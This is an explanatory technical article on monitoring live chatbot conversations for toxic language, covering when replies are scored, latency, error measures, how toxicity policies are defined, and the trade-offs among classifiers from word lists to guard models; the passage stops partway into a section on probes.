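# Monitoring live AI conversations for toxicity with fast classifiers

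## How a live conversation is scored

Toxicity monitoring means scoring the messages in a chatbot conversation for abusive, hateful, threatening, harassing or demeaning language while the conversation is still going on. The company that runs the chatbot (the operator) does this with a classifier, a model that reads text and returns a number for how toxic it appears. Each operator defines what counts as toxic in a written policy, and these definitions differ. The whole system that scores live conversations and passes on the results is called the monitor.

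Monitoring live AI conversations is routine. OpenAI runs automated tools over the prompts, replies and uploads in ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Microsoft runs classifiers on both the user's prompt and the model's reply for the models it offers to business customers, according to its *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*.

### Why monitor a model that already behaves well

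Developers train chatbot models to avoid toxic replies, and the training mostly works. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's usage rules, which is about one failure in 80. The requests covered far more than abusive language, and the model should have declined all of them, so the failure rate in ordinary conversation would be much lower.

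Operators still need to check more recent models themselves, because a developer's test results don't tell them their own failure rate. Anthropic reported high harmless response rates for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, and found that safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text an operator places ahead of every conversation) further improved how the model handled harmful requests. The same model can therefore behave differently for two operators. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built its test conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and ran them without the safeguards that surround the model in production. The card warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI continues to monitor the same categories after launch.

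*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model's training fails to stop it from producing harmful text, the text goes straight to the user unless something outside the model checks it. OpenAI counts classifiers among the production safeguards that make its models harder to jailbreak, or manipulate into giving answers they were trained to withhold. The jailbreak tests used biological, violent and cybersecurity requests. The case for an outside check also applies to toxicity, but the tests don't show how well a toxicity classifier would work.

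A small failure rate can also affect many users. The worked examples from here on use an invented service with 500,000 users, whose model writes 10 million replies a day, an average of 20 per user. Of those replies, 10,000 are toxic, a number chosen to keep the arithmetic easy rather than an estimate for any real company. That is only 0.1% of replies, but if each toxic reply reaches a different person, one user in 50 gets one each day.

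### From the user's message to the screen

A language model writes in tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. It produces them one at a time, and each new token depends on the user's message and all the tokens before it. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) timed two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on data-centre chips. The small version took 9.8 milliseconds per token and the large one 99.2, so a reply of 160 tokens, about a paragraph, would take 1.6 seconds from the small model and 16 seconds from the large one. To spare users a long wait before they can start reading, chatbot services usually stream the reply, showing it piece by piece while the model is still writing it.

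The classifier can check a conversation at several points. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a fairly complete setup that uses a guard model, which is a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. The user's message goes to the chatbot's model and the guard model at the same time. The guard model labels the message, and the operator's software uses the label to continue or end the conversation. If the conversation continues, each token of the reply goes to the guard model as soon as it is generated, so the software can stop a reply mid-sentence.

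Other services score much less often. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes how a developer can request scores along with a generated reply. The scores arrive only after the model has finished the whole reply, even if the reply was streaming to the user. Depending on the design, a single exchange might involve one check (one run of a classifier on one piece of text) or several hundred.

### Scores, flags and actions

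A classifier's score is the number it returns. OpenAI's moderation model returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harmful content. Four of these categories, harassment and hate with and without threats, fall under toxicity. Microsoft's system instead labels the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high.

The operator sets a threshold to turn each score into a yes or no. The system records a flag for any text that scores at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a reply that scores 0.71 gets a flag and one that scores 0.69 does not, although the classifier rated them almost the same.

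OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision", and notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. Similarly, a toxicity classifier can flag a reply that quotes a slur to explain why people find it offensive. Microsoft offers approved customers an "annotate only" setting, which returns the classifier's labels without blocking anything.

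When an operator does act, its actions can range from mild to severe. In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and in rare cases it bans the account. A mistaken flag does almost no harm if it only adds one to a daily count, but it can seriously harm a user if it closes their account. An operator that decides on flags and actions separately can flag generously and still require more evidence before doing anything serious to a user.

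### Scoring the message and scoring the reply

Scoring the user's message helps the operator find users who are abusive or who ask for abusive text, while scoring the reply helps show whether the chatbot produced any. The operator needs both scores because they often differ. For example, someone might paste in a hateful email they have received and ask how to answer it. That message contains toxic language, but a good reply to it would not.

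Li and colleagues built a dataset of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, including 6,091 harmless replies to harmful prompts and 160 harmful replies to harmless prompts. They collected harmful material on purpose and generated some of it with a model that lacked the usual safety training, so the counts don't measure how often either mismatch happens in live traffic. But because a harmless prompt can get a harmful reply, a monitor that scores only user messages will let some harmful replies through.

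Services therefore tend to keep the scores separate. OpenAI returns separate results for the model's input and its output, and Microsoft lets customers choose a different severity threshold for each. Kavumba and colleagues also stress that the classifier receives a user's message whole but has to judge a streaming reply while it is still unfinished.

### Holding text back or checking alongside

When a reply is streamed, the operator also has to choose whether to hold the text until it has been checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the two modes Amazon's cloud service offers. In the default, synchronous mode, the service holds each chunk of the reply until its check finishes. The user waits a little longer but sees only checked text. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. If the check finds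 a problem, the service blocks the chunks that follow, but the user may already have read the offending one.

Kavumba and colleagues call that gap the exposure window. *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guide for developers who add checks to their own products, also warns that when checks run in parallel with a stream, violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger". The guide's default is to finish every check before showing any output.

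An operator can also score a reply after the user has received all of it. This adds no delay, but it can't prevent the user from reading a toxic reply. The scores can still help with counting toxic replies, human review and decisions about accounts. Methods that release text quickly while limiting users' exposure to toxic text need classifiers that can judge unfinished sentences.

### Latency

Latency is the delay a check adds before the user sees text. It depends as much on when the check runs as on how fast the classifier is. *The Guardrail Tax* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues that users mostly feel the wait between pressing enter and seeing the first token. A 200-millisecond check on the user's message adds the full 200 milliseconds to that wait if it must finish before the model starts, but much less if the two start together.

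Monitoring can add little delay. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports timings for a monitor of the same name, which scores replies as they stream. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first token took 127 milliseconds with the monitor and 104 without it. A full 512-token reply took 10.8 seconds instead of 9.6, about 12% longer. Few users would notice the extra 23 milliseconds, but some might notice the extra 1.2 seconds, although they would already be reading the reply by then.

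In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the delay added by checks depends on how the operator schedules them. The classifier takes 36 milliseconds per check on average. For a 160-token reply divided into 16 chunks, one check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, while pausing the model for a check after every chunk adds 576. If the model writes the next chunk during each check, the added delay falls back to 36 milliseconds, as long as the model writes no faster than 160 tokens a second. The team estimated these delays by replaying stored replies and using the average check time, so the figures don't account for occasional slow checks.

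Slow checks are a real concern, and averages hide them. Engineers usually describe latency with two numbers. The median is the delay that half of all checks stay under. The 99th percentile, or p99, is the delay that 99% of checks stay under, so one check in 100 takes at least that long. A classifier can have a median of 40 milliseconds and a p99 of 400, for example because requests pile up in a queue at busy times. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) does the subtraction for a product that promises a first token within two seconds: a check with a p99 of 400 milliseconds leaves the model 1.6 seconds. (These are illustrative numbers from a blog, not measurements.)

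In the example service with one check per reply, the slowest 1% of checks affects 100,000 replies a day. A user who receives 20 replies a day has about an 18% chance of getting at least one slow check, since $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$. If the service instead paused for 16 checks during each reply, about 15% of all replies would include at least one check from the slowest 1%. Both calculations assume that slow checks fall at random. In practice they probably cluster at busy hours, so they would affect some users repeatedly and others not at all.

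### Measuring the errors

A fast classifier is of little use if its flags are wrong. To find out how often they are wrong, people label a sample of replies as toxic or not under the operator's policy, then compare their labels with the classifier's flags. Suppose they do this for 1,000 replies and get the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
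| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of replies that really are toxic: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of toxic replies that the classifier flagged: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the classifier flagged: 19 of 950, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are toxic: 40 of 59, or about 68%.

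The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many harmless replies are flagged. The false positive rate is calculated over all harmless replies, and precision over all flags. Here the classifier flags only 2% of harmless replies, yet 19 of its 59 flags, almost a third, are mistakes. The false positive rate matters to someone whose harmless reply might get blocked, while precision matters to a reviewer who has to work through the flags.

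Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. Precision depends on both the classifier and the prevalence. The prevalence in this table is 5%, 50 times that of the example service, where a far larger share of the same classifier's flags would be mistaken.

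## Deciding what counts as toxic

Before an operator can train or test a toxicity classifier, people have to label examples. They need a definition of toxicity specific enough that two people reading the same reply will usually give it the same label. Most classifiers learn the definition only through those labels. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier never sees the written policy and has to infer the rule from the differences between thousands of safe and unsafe examples. If the policy is unclear and labellers have to guess, the classifier learns from those guesses too.

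### Rude comments and harm categories

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service that scores text for websites and researchers. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, defines toxicity in *How it Works* as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit text.

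This definition depends on how readers react, so it suits a newspaper's comment section better than a chatbot. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who may put up with a demeaning answer because they need the help. Even on social media, toxic text doesn't reliably drive people away. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds led them to spend less time on the platform.

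Newer services mostly define toxicity by what the text does and whom it targets. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), hate has to concern a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or caste. Harassment can have any target, so it includes an attack on chess players.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) defines its categories differently. The Iris classifier has 14, and the one for hate speech and harassment covers only attacks on protected groups. Iris classifies threats under violence and sexual harassment under sex-related crimes.

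The table applies these published definitions to four invented remarks. The classifiers themselves might score them differently.

| Remark to a user | Perspective | OpenAI | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're too stupid to learn French." | Toxic | Harassment | No clear category |
| "Women are too stupid to code." | Toxic | Hate | Hate speech and harassment |
| "Ask me again and I'll break your legs." | Toxic | Harassment with threats | Violence and threats |
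| "Damn, that exam sounds hard." | Profanity only | None | None |

An operator who adopted the Iris definitions unchanged would have no clear rule against the first remark, although most users would call it abusive. The OpenAI and Iris lists also cover sexual content, self-harm and other subjects that have little to do with abuse. If an operator merges all of these into one "toxic" score, nobody can tell from the score which rule a reply broke.

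Differences in definition also affect test results. Ovalle and colleagues used two language models to compare the labels in ten public test sets with the Iris policy. For about 16% of items, both models flagged the original label as conflicting with the policy. Most of those items were originally labeled "harmful".

Classifiers disagree with each other too. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that, on the same tweets, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those from Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, but only 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation model. Part of the gap is probably because the study used the highest of OpenAI's category scores, which could be the one for violence or self-harm.

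### Perspective API from 2017 to 2026

Perspective launched in February 2017, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), and publishers including The New York Times and El País adopted it. The first version handled only English. Conversation AI, the research project that created its models, described Perspective's score as a measure of how closely a text resembled comments people had called toxic.

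The service was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described a later model that covered many languages at once and read text character by character, which helped it handle misspellings and emoji. They trained it on 38 million human-labelled records from the service's own traffic and kept it small so it would run fast.

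Researchers also came to rely on Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. Some developers therefore removed "toxic" text from a model's training data with the same classifier that researchers later used to grade the model. Any mistake in what Perspective classifies as toxic could go unnoticed in both steps.

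Drawing on earlier studies and Jigsaw's documentation, Hartmann and colleagues describe several faults in Perspective's design. It scored each text without information about the conversation or the speaker. Its labels also did not match its published definition, under which a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave. The labelling instructions required only one of the two, so a rude remark that would drive nobody away could still count as toxic.

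Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Jigsaw didn't document. That is roughly 80 words, so an insult in the second paragraph of a chatbot's reply could go unscored. Jigsaw normalised the scores to an even split of toxic and harmless text, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of toxicity on a service where one reply in 1,000 is toxic.

Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model without telling users about every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them with toxic text. Perspective's original scores, from 2020 or earlier, put 21,744 of the prompts in the toxic group. When the team rescored the same prompts in February 2023, that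 number fell to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to harmless, and 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, but its counts give 46%.

Rescoring old outputs also changed a public ranking of 37 language models, moving one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

The worst accuracy figure comes from a use that Jigsaw's definition doesn't really cover. It is an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number between 0 and 1:

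$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The classifier in the earlier table of 1,000 replies has a precision of 68% and a recall of 80%, which give an F1 of about 0.73. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of congressional tweets in which Perspective's F1 for detecting political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. But incivility differs from toxicity, since a politician can accuse an opponent of treason in polite language.

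Jigsaw published more about its classifier than most companies do, which made these faults easier to find. Hartmann and colleagues caution that closed competitors might be no better.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. Operators who relied on Perspective need a replacement, and they can't simply carry over their old thresholds because the alternatives define toxicity differently. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with it.

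### One sentence in four contexts

Labellers can have trouble applying even a definition that looks clear. For example, whether "People like you are vermin" is abusive depends on how the chatbot uses it, but a classifier that reads only that sentence has to give it the same score every time.

Suppose a user mentions their religion and the chatbot answers with this sentence. The reply is an insult and is toxic under all three definitions above. The policy's author still has to decide whether it matters if the user asked to be insulted. Some people ask chatbots to "roast" them, and an operator might allow jokes about a user's haircut but not an insult like this one.

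Now suppose a user asks the chatbot to translate a message they have received, and the translation is "People like you are vermin." The chatbot is repeating someone else's abuse, so the policy needs an exception for quoting, translating and summarising. The exception must apply only when the reply makes clear whose words these are. Otherwise a chatbot could insult the user and still comply with the policy by putting the insult in quotation marks.

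A villain in a novel might insult another character, and an operator with novelists among its users will want to allow that. Role-play is harder, because the chatbot speaks as the villain while the user plays the person being insulted. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether abuse of the user's character counts as abuse of the user, and what should end the exception, such as the user asking to stop.

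Finally, the user might want help answering a hateful post. The chatbot drafts a response that repeats the sentence and explains why it is wrong. This is counterspeech, which Perspective has sometimes mislabelled as hateful, and the policy should allow the repetition. If the draft also calls the original poster vermin, that is harassment under OpenAI's definition, which covers any target. An operator who thinks hateful posters deserve it would have to write an exception.

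OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends giving a model instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the policy, and four to six short examples. It advises against words like "generally", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person and stating which rule takes priority. For the example service, the criteria might read:

- Flag a reply that threatens, demeans or dehumanises the user or any other real person or group, even if the user asked for it. Allow light teasing on request.
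- Allow abusive words that the reply quotes, translates or summarises, if it makes clear whose words they are.
- Allow abuse between fictional characters, including in role-play. Flag it if a character stands for a real person or the user has asked to stop.
- Allow a reply to repeat abuse in order to reject it. Flag any new abuse it adds, whoever the target is.
- The exceptions override the first rule. If the conversation doesn't show who the target is, send the reply to a reviewer.

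Labellers and classifiers can apply these rules only if they see the conversation. Context can excuse a reply, but it can also make one look worse. For example, "That's typical of you people" looks mild alone but much worse after the user has mentioned their nationality. In controlled experiments, *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators judged more comments toxic when they could see the context.

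Some evidence suggests that spelling out exceptions helps. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave language models different amounts of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. With only the name and a short description of each label, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The test used public posts, many with images, rather than chatbot replies. The team judged only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe, so the F1 scores depend on how the models handled those few posts.

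### When labellers disagree

Written rules make labels more consistent. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) presents two datasets of offensive language labeled using prescriptive instructions, which tell annotators what rule to apply. People and language models agreed more often on these labels than on the original ones, which came from looser, descriptive instructions. But people can agree closely while applying a bad rule.

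People applying a detailed policy still disagree about some posts. Two of the Bluesky researchers labelled all 4,000 posts in their dataset and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of those posts were easy to label. When two of the researchers reviewed only the posts on which two language models had disagreed, and chose the better decision for each, their kappa was only 0.27. On posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, they agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. One model had tended to cite the policy's definition of "rude" and the other its exceptions, so the policy gave some support to both decisions.

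Labels also depend on who does the labelling. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. When Perspective gave a comment a high toxicity score but participants rated it low, Kumar and colleagues attributed the disagreement to profanity in 82% of cases. One such comment was "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff".

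Developers often settle such disagreements by majority vote, which discards information about how many people disagreed. If ten people label each reply, one that six call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten do, and one that four call toxic gets the same label as one that nobody does. If those four belong to the group the reply insults, the final label doesn't reflect their objection.

Majority labels can also hide what kind of mistakes a classifier makes. In the earlier table, the classifier missed 10 of 50 toxic replies, so its recall was 80%. Recall would be the same whether the labellers all agreed that those ten were toxic or split six to four, but in the first case the classifier is missing plain abuse, and in the second it is missing replies that people also disagree about.

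Alternatively, the operator can keep the share of votes as the label. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes Perspective's scores this way, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic would score 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading of Perspective's scores, but they want a successor's scores to reflect how much people agree, with a record of how different groups voted. Using vote shares requires more labellers per reply, since three people can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The operator still has to decide what share of votes is enough to flag a reply.

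### Fixed categories or a written policy

An operator can choose a classifier with a fixed list of categories or a guard model that takes a written policy as input each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the second type. It reasons about how the policy applies to a piece of text and returns a decision.

The main advantage is that the operator can change the rules quickly. They can tighten the exception for role-play by editing a sentence. With a fixed classifier, they would have to label new examples and retrain it, and if another company controls the classifier, they may not be able to change it at all. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading approach for new or fast-changing harms, for subtle cases and for developers with few labelled examples. The model's reasoning also helps a reviewer see which rule it applied. Operators can start from the ready-made policies for younger users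 that OpenAI released in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

The reasoning takes time, however. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at high effort and 146 at low effort. At 9.8 milliseconds per token, the speed of the small Llama model timed earlier, that would take about 17 seconds at high effort and 1.4 seconds at low effort. Iris writes nothing and returns all its scores after reading the text once. OpenAI sometimes runs its own policy-reading model in the background so as not to keep the user waiting.

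Fixed classifiers can also be more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Ovalle and colleagues compared models with each one's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe replies. Iris caught 56 of 59 hateful or harassing replies, and the next best model, Qwen3Guard, which also has fixed categories, caught 48. Across all types of harm, Iris caught 93% of harmful replies, while the two gpt-oss-safeguard models caught 35% and 31%.

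This comparison favours Iris, because its developer designed the test around the policy it had trained Iris on. Models that reason before answering also tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to find a threshold that meets a 5% limit. The gap was much smaller on the public test sets, after items that conflicted with the policy were removed. Iris had a mean F1 of 0.93 on replies, and the gpt-oss-safeguard models had 0.87 and 0.88. Three general-purpose models given the policy did about as well as Iris.

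A model that accepts a policy won't necessarily follow it. *LPG* (2026) notes that guard models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and rely on what they learned about safety in training. That would be a problem for unusual rules, such as one that lets a villain call someone vermin. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of categories, reached an F1 of only 0.14 on random Bluesky posts with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The ordinary Llama 4 model it was built from reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept custom policies, flagged 34% of the random posts.

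Long policies can work less well than shorter ones. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can handle about 10,000 tokens but that early tests point to 400 to 600 as the best length. It also reports a small loss of accuracy when the model has to apply several policies at once.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that lets the operator choose, for each request, which categories to check and how sensitive the check should be. A service for adults could turn off the sexual category without retraining. But choosing categories doesn't change what each one covers, so the operator couldn't add an exception for counterspeech this way.

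A policy-reading model that is too slow for live traffic can still be useful. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through the model before adopting the policy, to find vague definitions and borderline cases. The example service could try its rules on a few thousand stored replies, have people read the disputed ones, and fix the wording of the rules. It could then use language models to label training data for a faster classifier. Ovalle and colleagues built Iris partly this way, using a panel of language models to apply their policy to 60,361 training records. In a check against people, the panel matched the majority of three annotators on 83% of replies.

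## Choosing classifiers and combining them in stages

An operator with a written policy needs a classifier to apply it. The fastest classifiers score a text in a few milliseconds at almost no cost, while the slowest take over a second and cost thousands of times as much. Some large services combine two, running a cheap classifier on everything and a better one on the cases the first leaves uncertain.

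### Word lists and word counts

The simplest classifier searches each reply for words on a banned list and scores the reply 1 if it finds any and 0 if it doesn't. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen) proposes a moderation system that starts with this search and allots it less than a millisecond per message.

Word lists make a lot of mistakes. A list misses "h\*te" unless someone has added that spelling. It misses "People like you are vermin" unless it includes "vermin", in which case it also flags advice about rats. It can't distinguish a chatbot that insults the user from one that translates an insult.

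Putting a word list in front of a better classifier can make the results worse. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tried this on jailbreak prompts rather than toxic text. Their list of suspicious patterns decided 18% of the prompts without passing them to the classifier. The average time per prompt fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds, but F1 also fell, from 0.968 to 0.909, presumably because the classifier could not correct the list's mistakes. It is safer to treat a match as a reason to check the reply more carefully.

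Instead of banning words outright, an operator can train a classifier to weigh them. The cheapest one that Majhi and colleagues tested is a support vector machine (SVM). It counts the words and short phrases in a text, gives less importance to those that are common everywhere, and adds them up:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the adjusted count of word or phrase $j$, $w_j$ is a weight the classifier learned from labelled examples, and $b$ is a constant. "Idiot" might have a large positive weight and "thanks" a small negative one. The fastest version took 3.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor and cost under 20 cents per million texts.

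Majhi and colleagues also tested toxicity detection on about 648,000 texts, 8% of them toxic. An SVM caught half of the toxic texts, and 77% of its flags were correct. A two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model caught 93%, but only 44% of its flags were correct. Both had an F1 of 0.60, so an operator choosing by F1 alone would see no difference between a classifier that misses half of the toxic texts and one whose flags are mostly wrong. To compare them fairly, the operator would have to set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate and then compare recall.

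Gemma did better on hate speech, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.84 for the SVM, on a test set where half of the texts were hateful. A classifier that counts words mostly ignores their order, so it has little information for telling an insult from a defence against one when both use the same words. It handles odd spellings better if it also counts fragments of words. On jailbreak prompts with deliberately garbled spelling, an SVM that counted fragments had an F1 of 0.933, compared with 0.910 for one that counted whole words.

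### Small encoder models

An encoder model processes the whole text at once and turns it into a list of numbers that reflects word order and context. A final layer combines those numbers into a score. DistilBERT, a popular small encoder, has 66 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot's model.

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen trained DistilBERT on 2,613 chat messages from the online game Dota 2 and tested it on 654 others. It caught 92% of the toxic messages, and 95% of its flags were correct. On an ordinary processor, it took about 100 milliseconds per message and cost an estimated $5 per million messages. Training took 49 minutes on the same kind of hardware, so a small company could afford to repeat it often.

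The same study tested an SVM that used ready-made sentence encodings. It was faster, at 35 milliseconds, but caught only 61% of the toxic messages. The SVM was trained on Wikipedia comments, with no game chat, so some of DistilBERT's advantage probably came from its training data. An operator might gain as much from labelling a few thousand of its own replies as from choosing a better model.

Game messages are also much shorter than chatbot replies. DistilBERT can read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the operator would have to split long replies, and an insult in one piece could depend on something in an earlier one.

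### Hosted moderation services

With a hosted service, such as OpenAI's moderation service, the operator sends each text to another company's classifier and gets back scores, usually one for each category of harm. The operator has nothing to train or maintain, and some services are free. The delay includes network time and any queueing at the provider, so the operator needs to measure it from its own servers at busy hours and check the 99th percentile as well as the median.

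Relying on another company's classifier has its own risks. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change and is now closing it. A service can also fail for an hour, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to release replies unchecked or hold them. The operator also has to send users' conversations outside its own systems, which its privacy promises may not allow.

A hosted service can still be a good way to start. Pereira's *SafeChat* describes how DoorDash, a food delivery company, prepared to moderate the chat between its customers and couriers. For a couple of months, engineers sent messages to a free moderation service without acting on the results. They learned what kinds of abuse occurred and that only a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. They then used the data to train their own classifier.

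### Guard models

To use a guard model such as Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, the operator's software places the conversation in a template, often with a list of harm categories. The guard model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes any word, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software can use those probabilities as a score:

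$$s = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.3, the score is 0.67.

Yu and colleagues compared several guard models on complete replies, along with two general models that received only instructions. They built one of the five test sets themselves, alongside the training data for their guard model, SentGuard. The right-hand column excludes that test set.

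| Model | Mean F1, all five test sets | Mean F1, four outside test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 0.887 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.885 | 0.868 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.883 | 0.865 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.806 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.787 | 0.765 |

SentGuard ranks first across all five test sets and third across the four outside ones, but the top three models are too close to separate. The choice of test set affects scores much more than the choice among these three. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.93 on one outside set and 0.77 on another. The tests also cover harmful content in general, so a model could score well because it detects weapons advice, yet be mediocre at detecting insults. Newer, larger models aren't always better, as the two versions of Llama Guard show.

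Guard models differ a lot in speed. On one data-centre chip, Majhi and colleagues measured 41 milliseconds per text for a Llama Guard 3 model with one billion parameters and 418 for WildGuard, which has seven billion. Size explains only part of the difference. WildGuard also writes out three short judgements (whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it and whether the reply is harmful), and each extra token requires another pass through the model. SentGuard, with four billion parameters, averages 36 milliseconds.

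A guard model is also limited by the categories it learned. In the same study, Llama Guard 3 let through essentially all the jailbreak prompts because none of its categories covered them. An operator whose policy forbids insults should check that the guard model has a category for them before comparing F1 scores.

### General models with instructions

An operator can also give the policy to a general-purpose language model and ask for a judgement, which needs no training data.

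In the Dota 2 test, DistilBERT classified 94% of messages correctly, GPT-4 91% and GPT-3.5 79%. To save money, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen tried the GPT models on only 100 messages, which is too few to tell 91% from 94%. Adding five fixed examples to the instructions lowered the accuracy of both GPT models, with GPT-4 falling to 83%. Both are old models now, but GPT-5.5 also scored below the best guard models in the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

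Speed and cost are the larger obstacles. GPT-3.5 took 0.7 seconds per message and GPT-4 took 1.1, at about $1,400 per million messages. Pereira reports that DoorDash's calls to language models take 2 to 10 seconds on average.

DoorDash asks a model to score separately how threatening, how profane and how sexual a message is. Pereira also advises against asking whether a message is "safe", because people don't agree on what that means. She finds the separate scores more stable, and DoorDash can change the threshold for one kind of abuse without affecting the others.

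The table compares the measured times with estimated costs.

| Classifier | Time per text | Cost per million texts | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | 3.4 ms | under $0.20 | Majhi and colleagues |
| DeBERTa-v3 (small encoder) | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | Majhi and colleagues |
| DistilBERT (small encoder) | 100 ms | $5 | Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 41 ms | about $12 | Majhi and colleagues |
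| WildGuard 7B | 418 ms | about $117 | Majhi and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 1,100 ms | about $1,400 | Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen |

The costs for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are based on the machine rent that Majhi and colleagues used for DeBERTa-v3. That rent is for a cheaper chip than the one they used for timing, so the real costs could be higher. But they ran one text at a time, and a busy service can save money by processing many texts together. At these rates, the example service would pay about $50 a day to check its 10 million replies with DistilBERT, $1,170 with WildGuard and $14,000 with GPT-4. Long replies would cost more than the short texts in these tests.

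### Probes

A probe is much cheaper than a guard model because it reuses work that the chatbot's model has already done. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the model needs anyway to choose the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = b + \sum_i w_i x_{t,i}$$

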